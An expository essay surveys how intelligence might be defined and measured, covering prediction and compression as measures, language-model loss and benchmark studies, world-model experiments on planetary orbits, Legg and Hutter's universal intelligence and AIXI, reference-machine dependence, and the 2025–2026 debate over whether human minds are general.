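Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, brought the idea to a wide readership with *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee. He argued that the neocortex stores sequences of experience and uses them to predict what a person will sense next. For example, if somebody moved the handle of your front door an inch while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it. You would also notice a change in the door's weight or a new squeak. Hawkins thought it implausible that the brain checks a list of door properties, and concluded that it predicts all of them and detects when a prediction fails. The example is good evidence that people predict constantly, but weaker evidence that prediction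 makes one person more intelligent than another, since nearly everybody would notice the handle.

Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in 2006 for compressing a fixed extract from the English Wikipedia into the fewest bytes. The extract was originally 100 million bytes long, and has been a billion since 2020. The decompression program counts towards the total, so contestants can't hide the text inside it. By 2024 the record for the billion-byte extract was about 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte.

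Delétang and colleagues tested language models on the same billion bytes. Llama 2, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, reduced the file to 8.9 per cent of its size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the compression program gzip. But Llama 2 itself takes up about 14 billion bytes, and including them, as the Hutter Prize would, brings the total to 1,409 per cent of the original. A model with 3.2 million parameters reduced the file to 17.0 per cent, or 17.7 per cent with the model included. Which model compresses better therefore depends on whether its own size is counted, at least until the archive is large enough to make that size negligible.

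Compression also depends on the kind of data. The tiny model, trained only on Wikipedia, expanded photographs to 216 per cent of their original size, while gzip reduced them to about 70 per cent. Chinchilla, a much larger DeepMind model trained mainly on text, reduced photographs to 43.4 per cent and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a specialised image format, reduced the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a specialised audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent. Chinchilla's figures exclude the size of the model itself, but in 2023 they were a striking sign that skill at predicting text can carry over to images and sound.

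In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas draws on the success of such models to argue that prediction is the basis of intelligence in both brains and machines, not just a way to imitate it. A machine that continues any text well has to continue sums, translations and arguments well. But his definition of intelligence includes influencing one's future as well as predicting it.

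### A zero, equal units and a problem of weight

Unlike IQ, predictive loss has a fixed zero and a constant unit. A loss of zero means, in any units, that the predictor gave every actual outcome a probability of 1. One bit less surprise always means that the predictor gave the outcome twice the probability. Halving the loss also halves the size of the compressed file. Predictive loss is therefore a ratio scale in Stevens's classification, like length.

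However, zero on this scale means perfect prediction, not an absence of intelligence. Counting the bits a predictor saves compared with random guessing reverses the scale, and gives 12 in the four-letter example. Perfect prediction is also impossible for most data. *Know Your Limits* (2025) starts from the entropy of language, the uncertainty about the next word or letter that remains for even the best predictor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that the entropy of printed English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If one model has a loss of 0.9 bits per letter and another 0.8, the first has one and a half times as much avoidable loss if the entropy is 0.6, and twice as much if it is 0.7.

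A more serious problem is that bits measure how surprising data are, regardless of their importance. Suppose an archive contains a million characters of family correspondence and 100 observations of a comet. One predictor has learned the family's spelling habits, which raises the probability it gives each correct character by 0.7 per cent and saves 0.01 bits per character. Another has found the law that governs the comet, which raises the probability it gives each correct forecast by a factor of 1,024 and saves 10 bits per observation. Yet the first predictor saves 10,000 bits in total and the second saves 1,000.

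With 1,000 observations in the archive they would tie, and with 10,000 the astronomer would save ten times as much. A longer archive with the same mixture of contents would not change that ratio, because both savings would grow in proportion. Each unit saved is the same amount of storage, but the ranking still depends on what somebody put in the archive, just as the pocket calculator's average loss depended on the share of sums.

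### Loss and test scores in language models

The choice of text might not matter much in practice if models that predict one kind of text well also do well at most other things. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, using 31 publicly available models from many organisations. They measured each model's loss in bits per character on web pages, computer code and mathematics papers chosen to be too new for the models to have trained on. The losses had a correlation of −0.93 with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and a straight line predicted those averages to within about 3 percentage points.

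Loss predicted scores better when the text matched the task. Loss on web pages was a much poorer guide to mathematics scores, and loss on code was a poorer guide to general knowledge. For mathematics problems that the models had to solve by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone. Huang and colleagues left three models out of the mathematics comparison because those models showed signs of having trained on the benchmark questions. Larger models with more training tend to have both lower loss and higher scores, so a strong correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

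A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the earlier coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation, which cast doubt on the straight line. They suspected the tests, which covered only Python code completion and penalised models for answers in the wrong format. So they gave every model the same brief extra training on answer formats, and tested code writing, repair, explanation and reasoning in several languages. They measured loss on 17 million characters of code published after the models' training data.

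The relation reappeared, with a correlation of −0.956, but between loss and the logarithm of the score. If the relation were linear, equal reductions in loss might raise a model's score from 40 to 50 and then 60. In a logarithmic relation, each reduction multiplies the score by the same factor, so the score would rise from 40 to 50 and then 62.5. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one. Those errors seem to be on different scales, one in logarithms of scores and the other in scores, so the smaller error is weaker evidence for the logarithmic fit than it looks. Neither fit can show how much intelligence a one-bit reduction in loss represents, because benchmark points have the same weakness as exam marks.

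Both studies also tested models before the final training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Huang and colleagues point out that after this training a model predicts answers to requests rather than arbitrary text. Its loss on web pages may then rise even as it becomes more useful.

### Predicting planets without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a good predictor has found the law behind its data. The test draws on the history of astronomy, in which Kepler could predict where a planet would be before Newton explained why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, weekly for half of the systems and every six months for the rest. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models,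 to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word.

The model's forecasts for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the model had learned by looking at how it generalised from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of those quantities, trained a copy of the model on each set, and looked at its answers for other orbits. A model that relied on those quantities would give similar answers for similar states. The copies often gave different answers for similar states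 and similar answers for very different ones.

The researchers then gave the model the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its estimates for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its estimates. Newton's formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's formula in all five samples when a simple predictor worked from the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method doesn't explain the wrong formulas.

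Transformers trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. One trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained such models further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had errors but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The models had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, but had lost some of the rest. Learning to predict moves still helped with another task, since a transformer with that training could learn to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without it.

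The planetary result is less surprising because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet kept to the same perfect ellipse. Kepler's rules describe such a world completely, and Newton's law would not have saved any more bits. Vafa and colleagues also gave three general language models from early 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a few force values without saying what the numbers represented. Those models also failed, but they were tested on only five solar systems, so the result is weak evidence about their successors.

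### Replies and new experiments in 2026

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate words, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that in its internal map of space, a circular orbit had broken up into four blurred clumps. Without an accurate map, a model can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

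Liu and colleagues therefore trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not compound. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they received. When a model received the last 100, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it received only the last two, they could read the force almost perfectly, but the dimensions less well. They call the first kind of model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

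Over short intervals, the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one is nearly proportional to the acceleration, so any model that predicts well from two positions, as the Newtonian model did, has in effect calculated the force. Liu and colleagues also used one fixed mass for the sun, so they tested how force depends on distance but not on mass. Their most important finding for the definition of intelligence is that the Keplerian model, with its longer memory, made better predictions. Ranking the two models by predictive loss would therefore favor the one with the poorer representation of force.

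In November, Christou, Kar and colleagues (*Where Structure Enters a World Model*, 2026) returned to models that predict positions as words. They trained some to also report the planet's angular momentum, which measures its rotation about the star and stays constant along an orbit. Each model received 32 positions and had to predict the next 128 on its own. The errors below are averages over three training runs, with distances in astronomical units (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

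| Model | Squared error in position (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Also trained on angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions, with a component for how pairs of bodies move | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Training on a conserved physical quantity made the forecasts much better, which fits the view that good prediction and physical knowledge go together. But the evidence that conservation mattered is weak. In a larger comparison of five runs, the models trained on angular momentum beat those trained only to predict in all five, but beat those trained on a similar quantity that is not conserved in only three. The last row shows that the most accurate model violated the conservation law more than two of the others did.

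A model can even learn a physical law and then violate it in its own predictions. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained a network on videos of a frictionless pendulum and searched its internal state for any quantity that stayed constant. In three separately trained networks, the search found a quantity that correlated at about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy. It held steady while the network received real video but drifted when the network had to predict the continuation. Pushing the quantity back to its starting value at each step reduced the network's errors by about 3 per cent.

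Bao also ran the search on untrained networks, and in one of them it found a quantity that correlated with energy at 0.91. This is a reason for caution about Liu's method too, since a network doesn't necessarily use the information that one can read out of it. The search found nothing comparable in networks trained on a pendulum with friction, where energy is not constant, so training does matter. But this was a single pendulum, and for one of the three networks some random corrections helped more than the right one.

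### Predictions that nobody acts on

Chen argues that prediction is not enough for intelligence. If two people predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are still equally intelligent when measured by predictive loss. A weather-forecasting system would also count as highly intelligent by this measure, though most people don't think it is.

Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. The added ability, "gainability", consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves the olive presses cheaply and rents them out at harvest time, and Chen considers her more intelligent. Others have also combined prediction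 with a way of benefiting from it. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI joins Solomonoff's predictor to a rule for choosing actions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares speak of prediction and steering.

The addition brings the definition closer to ordinary usage, but it means intelligence is no longer a single number. Chen grants that someone who predicts poorly but has many ideas for action can be highly intelligent, so each ability can make up for a lack of the other, but the proposal doesn't specify by how much. Benefit also depends on what an agent values. Chen accepts this because everyday judgements of intelligence already depend on people's beliefs and desires. Chen also divides prediction into slow simulation that an agent starts by itself and fast reaction to events, and wants separate tests for them.

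In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, showed how much a gambler can gain from better predictions in one special case. Suppose a bookmaker pays even money on a coin, and the gambler knows that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time. She saves 0.19 bits per toss compared with a predictor that assumes a fair coin. If she bets the right share of her money each time, it grows in the long run by a factor of 2^0.19 per toss, or about 14 per cent, and a saving of one full bit per toss would double it each time. This result holds only if she can keep betting and reinvesting her winnings, and if her bets don't affect the outcome. In other situations, the value of a bit depends on what it is about, since a bit of information about tomorrow's rain can save a harvest while a bit about a stranger's spelling can be useless.

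### Necessary but not sufficient

Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world, and a defender of prediction could say the same of intelligence in general. Chen supports the claim that prediction is necessary by arguing that an agent unable to foresee the results of its actions might as well act at random. This is too strong for simple organisms, since a plant that grows towards the light does well by a fixed response, without forecasting anything. The argument is much more plausible for agents that face unfamiliar situations, where they have no ready-made response.

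But a necessary condition can only rule out candidates, not rank the rest. Drivers need eyesight, but the driver with the sharpest eyesight is not always the best. To use prediction as a measure of intelligence, its defender has to claim that better prediction means more intelligence. The Keplerian model that out-predicted the Newtonian one is a counterexample, at least for anyone who thinks that understanding forces takes more intelligence than extending elliptical orbits. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and denies that prediction is the purpose of science.

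The defender's best answer is to ask for harder predictions, such as where the planet would go if the sun's mass doubled or a rocket pushed it. A model that continued the old ellipse would then fail, and one that used Newton's law should win on loss alone. Liu and colleagues expect this but did not test it. Christou and colleagues did ask their models to predict the direction of the force for stars of double mass, and the best of nine averaged 0.41, where 1 is perfect. A wide enough range of such questions would favor models that use laws over models that continue familiar patterns. Somebody must still decide which questions to include and how much each counts. Solomonoff's weights could be used to settle this for every computable case at once, but somebody must first choose a programming language, and nobody could compute the resulting score exactly.

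## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments, 2000 to 2026

Many AI researchers judge a mind by the goals it achieves, not by how well it predicts. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first reasoning programs, described intelligent action as behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. Neither definition includes a way to combine success at different goals into a single score. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter mathematically described a perfect goal-achieving agent, and in 2007 he and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used that work to define a measure of intelligence.

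### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. A tester can set almost any task by choosing what earns the reward, and does not need language to do so, just as a trainer can teach a dog with treats.

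In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, earning a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing 2 is right 81 per cent of the time and guessing 1 only 18 per cent. Nobody tells the player about the bias, so a good player has to notice it.

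The result also depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and sticks to it. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. AI researchers often handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. But each rate would give a different definition of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single one, so they allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, so it lies between 0 and 1. Early and late rewards still have to be weighed against each other, but each environment now sets the weighting.

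### Weights for infinitely many environments

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Solomonoff's weighting of programs.

They justify this by pointing out that ordinary intelligence tests, such as Raven's matrices, reward the simplest pattern. After 2, 4, 6 and 8 the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58.

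That preference can sometimes lead to a bad outcome. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Each time you say yes, you keep the note, but when you say yes to the thirteenth, the stranger shoots you. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, and they want a measure on which such answers score well on average.

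The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The programming language in which these lengths are measured is called the reference machine. Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves the weight. Complexity is different from difficulty, since an environment with very intricate scenery is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

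An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its values in all these environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ in the class.

The formula ranks some simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best, scores higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores lower than the agent with the table, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. Legg and Hutter think a measure of general intelligence should rank Deep Blue this way. They are less certain about people, but suggest that a person might not score very high compared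 with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### The perfect agent that nobody can build

The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, giving more weight to environments that are simpler and that make that experience more probable. It then calculates the weighted average reward for each possible course of action across those environments and takes the first step of the best one.

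Nobody can build AIXI, because nobody can compute K. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the obstacle is that some programs never finish. Even someone who knew K would have too many possible futures to consider. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations per turn, there are 10⁴⁰ possible futures over just 20 turns. Because nobody can compute K, nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence either.

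Legg and Hutter accept this. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern of any kind, although a tester can check for only some patterns. Legg and Hutter think intelligence also needs a clean definition first and approximate tests afterwards.

AIXI has the best average performance over all environments, but other agents can do better in the real world. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system would be a better driver because it has built-in information about roads, though it would do worse than AIXI in most other environments.

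### Testing agents on random programs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) replaced the infinite sum with a sample. Legg and Veness generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight commands, and used each program as an environment. A random generator is more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so the sample favours simple environments without anyone having to calculate K. The software discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. Each program ran twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

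Legg and Veness tested six agents, all but the slowest on 10,000 samples. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the expected order, from worst to best: a random agent, an agent that only tracks each action's average reward, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method of learning from rewards), and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. MC-AIXI lost first place in shorter trials because it learns slowly. The length of the test therefore affects the ranking, as it did for the explorer who fell behind over 100 turns and led after 1,000. When Legg and Veness gave MC-AIXI more computation for planning, its score rose consistently.

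Legg and Veness also varied the reference machine. BF programs write symbols on a tape, and the main tests used five different symbols. Using 2, 10 or 20 symbols, or swapping the order in which the program reports observations and rewards, gave much the same results. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because these are small changes to one language. They expect that a language designed for handling lists would give more weight to environments built from lists, and that one designed for logic would give more weight to environments with logical rules.

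Legg and Veness also describe a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. The test used environments with only three to nine states, connected at random. They suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. The result supports the doubt about how high a person would score, but it is little evidence about environments in which people have an advantage.

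### Two agents and two rankings

An example with three environments shows how the weights can decide the ranking. Suppose two agents do equally well everywhere else.

| Environment | Agent A's value | Agent B's value | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so A is more intelligent. The second machine is a programming language in which environment 3 has the shortest description and environment 1 the longest. On this machine, A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.65, so B is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

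*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) shows that, for a large class of such measures, there is a single environment in which every agent's expected reward equals its intelligence score. This environment can be thought of as picking one of the original environments at random, according to the weights, and placing the agent in it. On this view, universal intelligence is skill in a single environment, which depends on the choice of reference machine.

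With a fixed machine, the score has a unit. A's lead of 0.025 on the first machine means A can expect 0.025 more reward from the lottery. The zero is less useful. No agent can score exactly 0, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. With suitably symmetric weights, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, so an agent that scores 0.8 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 0.4, which does worse than chance. Setting the random agent's score to zero, as Legg and Veness did, allows ratios, but they compare only the agents' advantages over random play on a particular machine.

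### How far the machine can move a score

Changing the reference machine hardly matters to a predictor in the long run, because it adds at most a fixed number of bits to the predictor's total loss. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee holds for agents. They constructed machines that give a very high weight to an environment where the agent must follow a certain policy and gets zero reward for ever after a single deviation. An AIXI that starts with these weights follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, even if a much better option is one step away.

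A predictor that starts with bad weights corrects them because it receives the next observation whatever it predicts. But this AIXI never tries the forbidden action, so it gets no evidence that the punishment was imaginary. Its score on an ordinary machine's scale can be close to the lowest that any agent could get.

The choice of machine can also distort the scale rather than the agent. Any version of AIXI scores almost 0 on some machine where other agents score almost 1. Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some machine. In one construction, 99.9 per cent of the weight goes to an environment in which the first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first action.

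These machines can be quite close to ordinary ones by the usual measure, the length of the program that translates between them. If the tiny reward is 0.001, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run on the rigged one. Ten bits are negligible when compressing a library, but each one halves an environment's weight, so ordinary environments count for about a thousandth as much.

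One reply is that a sensible person would choose a natural machine over a rigged one. Legg and Hutter expect highly intelligent agents to score well on any simple machine. But "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators to and from a trusted machine, but object that somebody would still have to choose that machine. A rigged machine that favours a very simple policy, such as doing nothing, might also meet this requirement.

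Another reply is to narrow the class of environments. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, note that the same formula works for a smaller class and propose games. A narrower class can also protect the agent from its own bad starting weights. Leike and Hutter mention a class in which the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. In such a class, a sufficiently patient agent of AIXI's kind eventually learns to act optimally. But some mistakes in real life are permanent, and even in that class somebody has to choose the weights for comparing less capable agents.

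Leike and Hutter themselves conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the reference machine. This seems right, but the measure may still be useful, just as runners' times are useful for comparison when we know the course. But under this formula, a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another has no definite meaning unless we specify the machine.

### Can ordinary numbers rank agents at all?

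The mathematician Samuel Alexander has asked whether ranking agents requires adding up their rewards. His paper *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats environments as voters, each voting for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin.

Ranking agents by majority vote across environments can produce a cycle. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order in one environment, in the order B, C, A in another, and in the order C, A, B in a third. A then beats B in two of the three environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. If a voting rule for finitely many voters and at least three options always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how voters rank those two, then one voter must be a dictator, whose preferences always win. When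 the voters are environments, a dictator reduces the test to a single environment. If that environment involves no chance, an agent that blindly replayed a clever agent's moves would do just as well as the clever agent.

Alexander uses the fact that an election with infinitely many voters can avoid a dictator. He ranks agents with an ultrafilter, a list of the sets of environments that count as winning coalitions. The list contains exactly one of any set and its complement, and if it contains two sets, it also contains their overlap. If A beats B throughout one winning coalition and B beats C throughout another, A beats C wherever the two overlap, and the overlap also wins, so the ranking has no circles. But different ultrafilters can give different rankings, so Alexander's method replaces the choice of weights with the choice of an ultrafilter. That choice is even harder to make, because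 nobody can write down an example of the dictator-free kind, although mathematicians can prove that it exists.

He also found that comparisons can depend on attitudes to risk. For example, a copy of an agent that stops playing as soon as it has earned one point can never do better than the original in environments that only give rewards. If environments can also punish, the copy sometimes does better by stopping before it is punished. Which of the two is more intelligent then depends on how much one values safety.

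Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, raises a different doubt, about whether real numbers can measure intelligence. The problem arises if there is an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another agent significantly more intelligent than all of them. If a significant difference is at least 10 points and the first agent scores 0, the second scores at least 10, the third at least 20, and so on without limit. No number is then high enough for the agent above them all. Legg and Hutter's scale stops at 1, so it has room for only a hundred steps of 0.01.

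Alexander calls it plausible that intelligence has this structure, but he doesn't prove it. He points to mathematical theories, which have this structure. One can build an endless series of theories in which each proves that the previous one is free of contradictions, and then another that proves this for all of them.

His argument concerns the size of the gaps between scores, not the order of the agents. The agents in the series could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with the agent above them all at 1. These scores rank every agent correctly, but the gaps shrink towards zero even though each improvement is significant. Ordinary numbers can express any consistent ranking of computer programs, because one can number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The problem needs infinitely many agents, so it can't arise among the machines that people have built. But it counts against the assumption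 that a scale with meaningful steps must exist for all possible minds.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, one of which is that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

There are eight sequences of three binary digits. A predictor that sees the first two digits and guesses the third will be right about four of the eight, whatever rule it uses, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. For example, a predictor that always guesses that the third digit will repeat the second is right about 000, 011, 100 and 111, while one that always guesses a change is right about 001, 010, 101 and 110.

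The theorem shows that a learner can't do better than chance without some assumption about which problems it will meet. It doesn't show that all learners are equally good in the actual world, which doesn't present all possible problems equally often. Almost all sequences of a million digits have no pattern, but most of what people need to predict, from tides to grammar, has one. The theorem explains why Legg and Hutter had to choose weights, but it doesn't refute them, because their weights are deliberately unequal. Those weights favour sequences with patterns, so an agent that finds patterns scores higher.

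### Are human minds general?

This theoretical question became a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" and argued that human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", the technology news site The Decoder reported. Hassabis wrote that brains are extremely general, and Elon Musk sided with him.

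LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They describe Hassabis's position as the claim that a brain, like a universal computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They doubt this, and add that under realistic limits people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

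Neither kind of generality ranks minds very well. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop can also run any program, including any learning program, so it would be as general as a person in Hassabis's sense. The opposite argument, from the number of possible problems, would deny generality to computers as well as people. One kind of task requires a yes or no for every combination of a hundred yes-or-no facts. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, and in almost every such task the answers are unrelated, so no person or computer could learn them all. A useful claim about human generality has to lie between these extremes and specify the tasks and resources involved.

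Goldfeder and colleagues are more persuasive when they give examples. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is any good at chess. He is superb compared with other people, but programs that play far better are no longer difficult to write. By the standard of those programs, humans in general are bad at chess, and Carlsen is only less bad. Bats and other animals also find their way by echo far better than people can.

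They would replace artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They write that the closest definition to theirs is François Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills.

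Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible because, they argue, no finite system can be strong at everything computable. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and argue that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. But universal intelligence doesn't require strength everywhere. An agent could score well by succeeding in the simpler environments, which get most of the weight in the score, and failing in the rest. They also object that the definition emphasizes ability over adaptability. However, Legg and Hutter's agents have to discover what each environment rewards, and those that learn faster generally collect more reward.

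The new measure still has the problem of how to weight different tasks. Suppose one system learns to translate a language in one day and to repair an engine in nine, while another needs four days for each. The first averages five days per task and the second averages four, so the second is faster. If translation counts three times as much as repair, the first system's average falls to three days, and it becomes the faster one. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to those with "utility". The exact meaning of that term is the main question for anyone who wants a single number, but they leave it undefined and regard it as a separate question.

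They sum up their case for specialists by saying that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Their best evidence is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that task. They concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks are related, and that a single large model can send different questions to different specialised parts. So their argument may be more about how a system is built than about how many tasks it can do, since a machine made of many specialists could still do well on a broad test.

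Their emphasis on learning captures something that a list of present abilities leaves out. In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder.

### General relative to what?

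A month before LeCun's paper, Majumdar (2026) argued in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is generally intelligent" is an incomplete sentence, like "this town is to the left". To complete it, one has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The proof that frequency matters is that any system that does well on one task and badly on another can pass a given standard of generality if only the first task ever comes up, but fails if only the second does.

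Majumdar applies this to people too. Human abilities reflect the tasks people face in their surroundings and cultures, so "human-level" doesn't name a fixed amount of generality either.

He also argues that generality is fragile, since arbitrarily small changes in how often tasks come up can destroy it. But his proof shows this only for changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails at no more than 5 per cent of tasks, and it actually fails at 1 per cent. If 6 per cent of the work shifts to a task it can't do, its failure rate rises to about 7 per cent and it no longer qualifies. If only 1 per cent shifts, the rate rises to about 2 per cent and the system still qualifies.

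Majumdar rejects judging each system on its worst task as a way to do without frequencies. By that measure, agent A, with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, would score 0.2 on any reference machine, and agent B, with 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, would score 0.4. Majumdar's objection is that a single extra task at which B gets nothing would reduce its score to zero, however well it did at everything else.

An agent C with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 can be ranked without such a device. It never does worse than A or B and sometimes does better, so it ranks above both as long as every environment has some weight. This works only for a limited set of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent has this advantage over another across all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes its rival for doing anything else. Nobody has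 reason to care about most such environments, so a defender of general intelligence can fairly leave them out and compare agents on tasks that matter.

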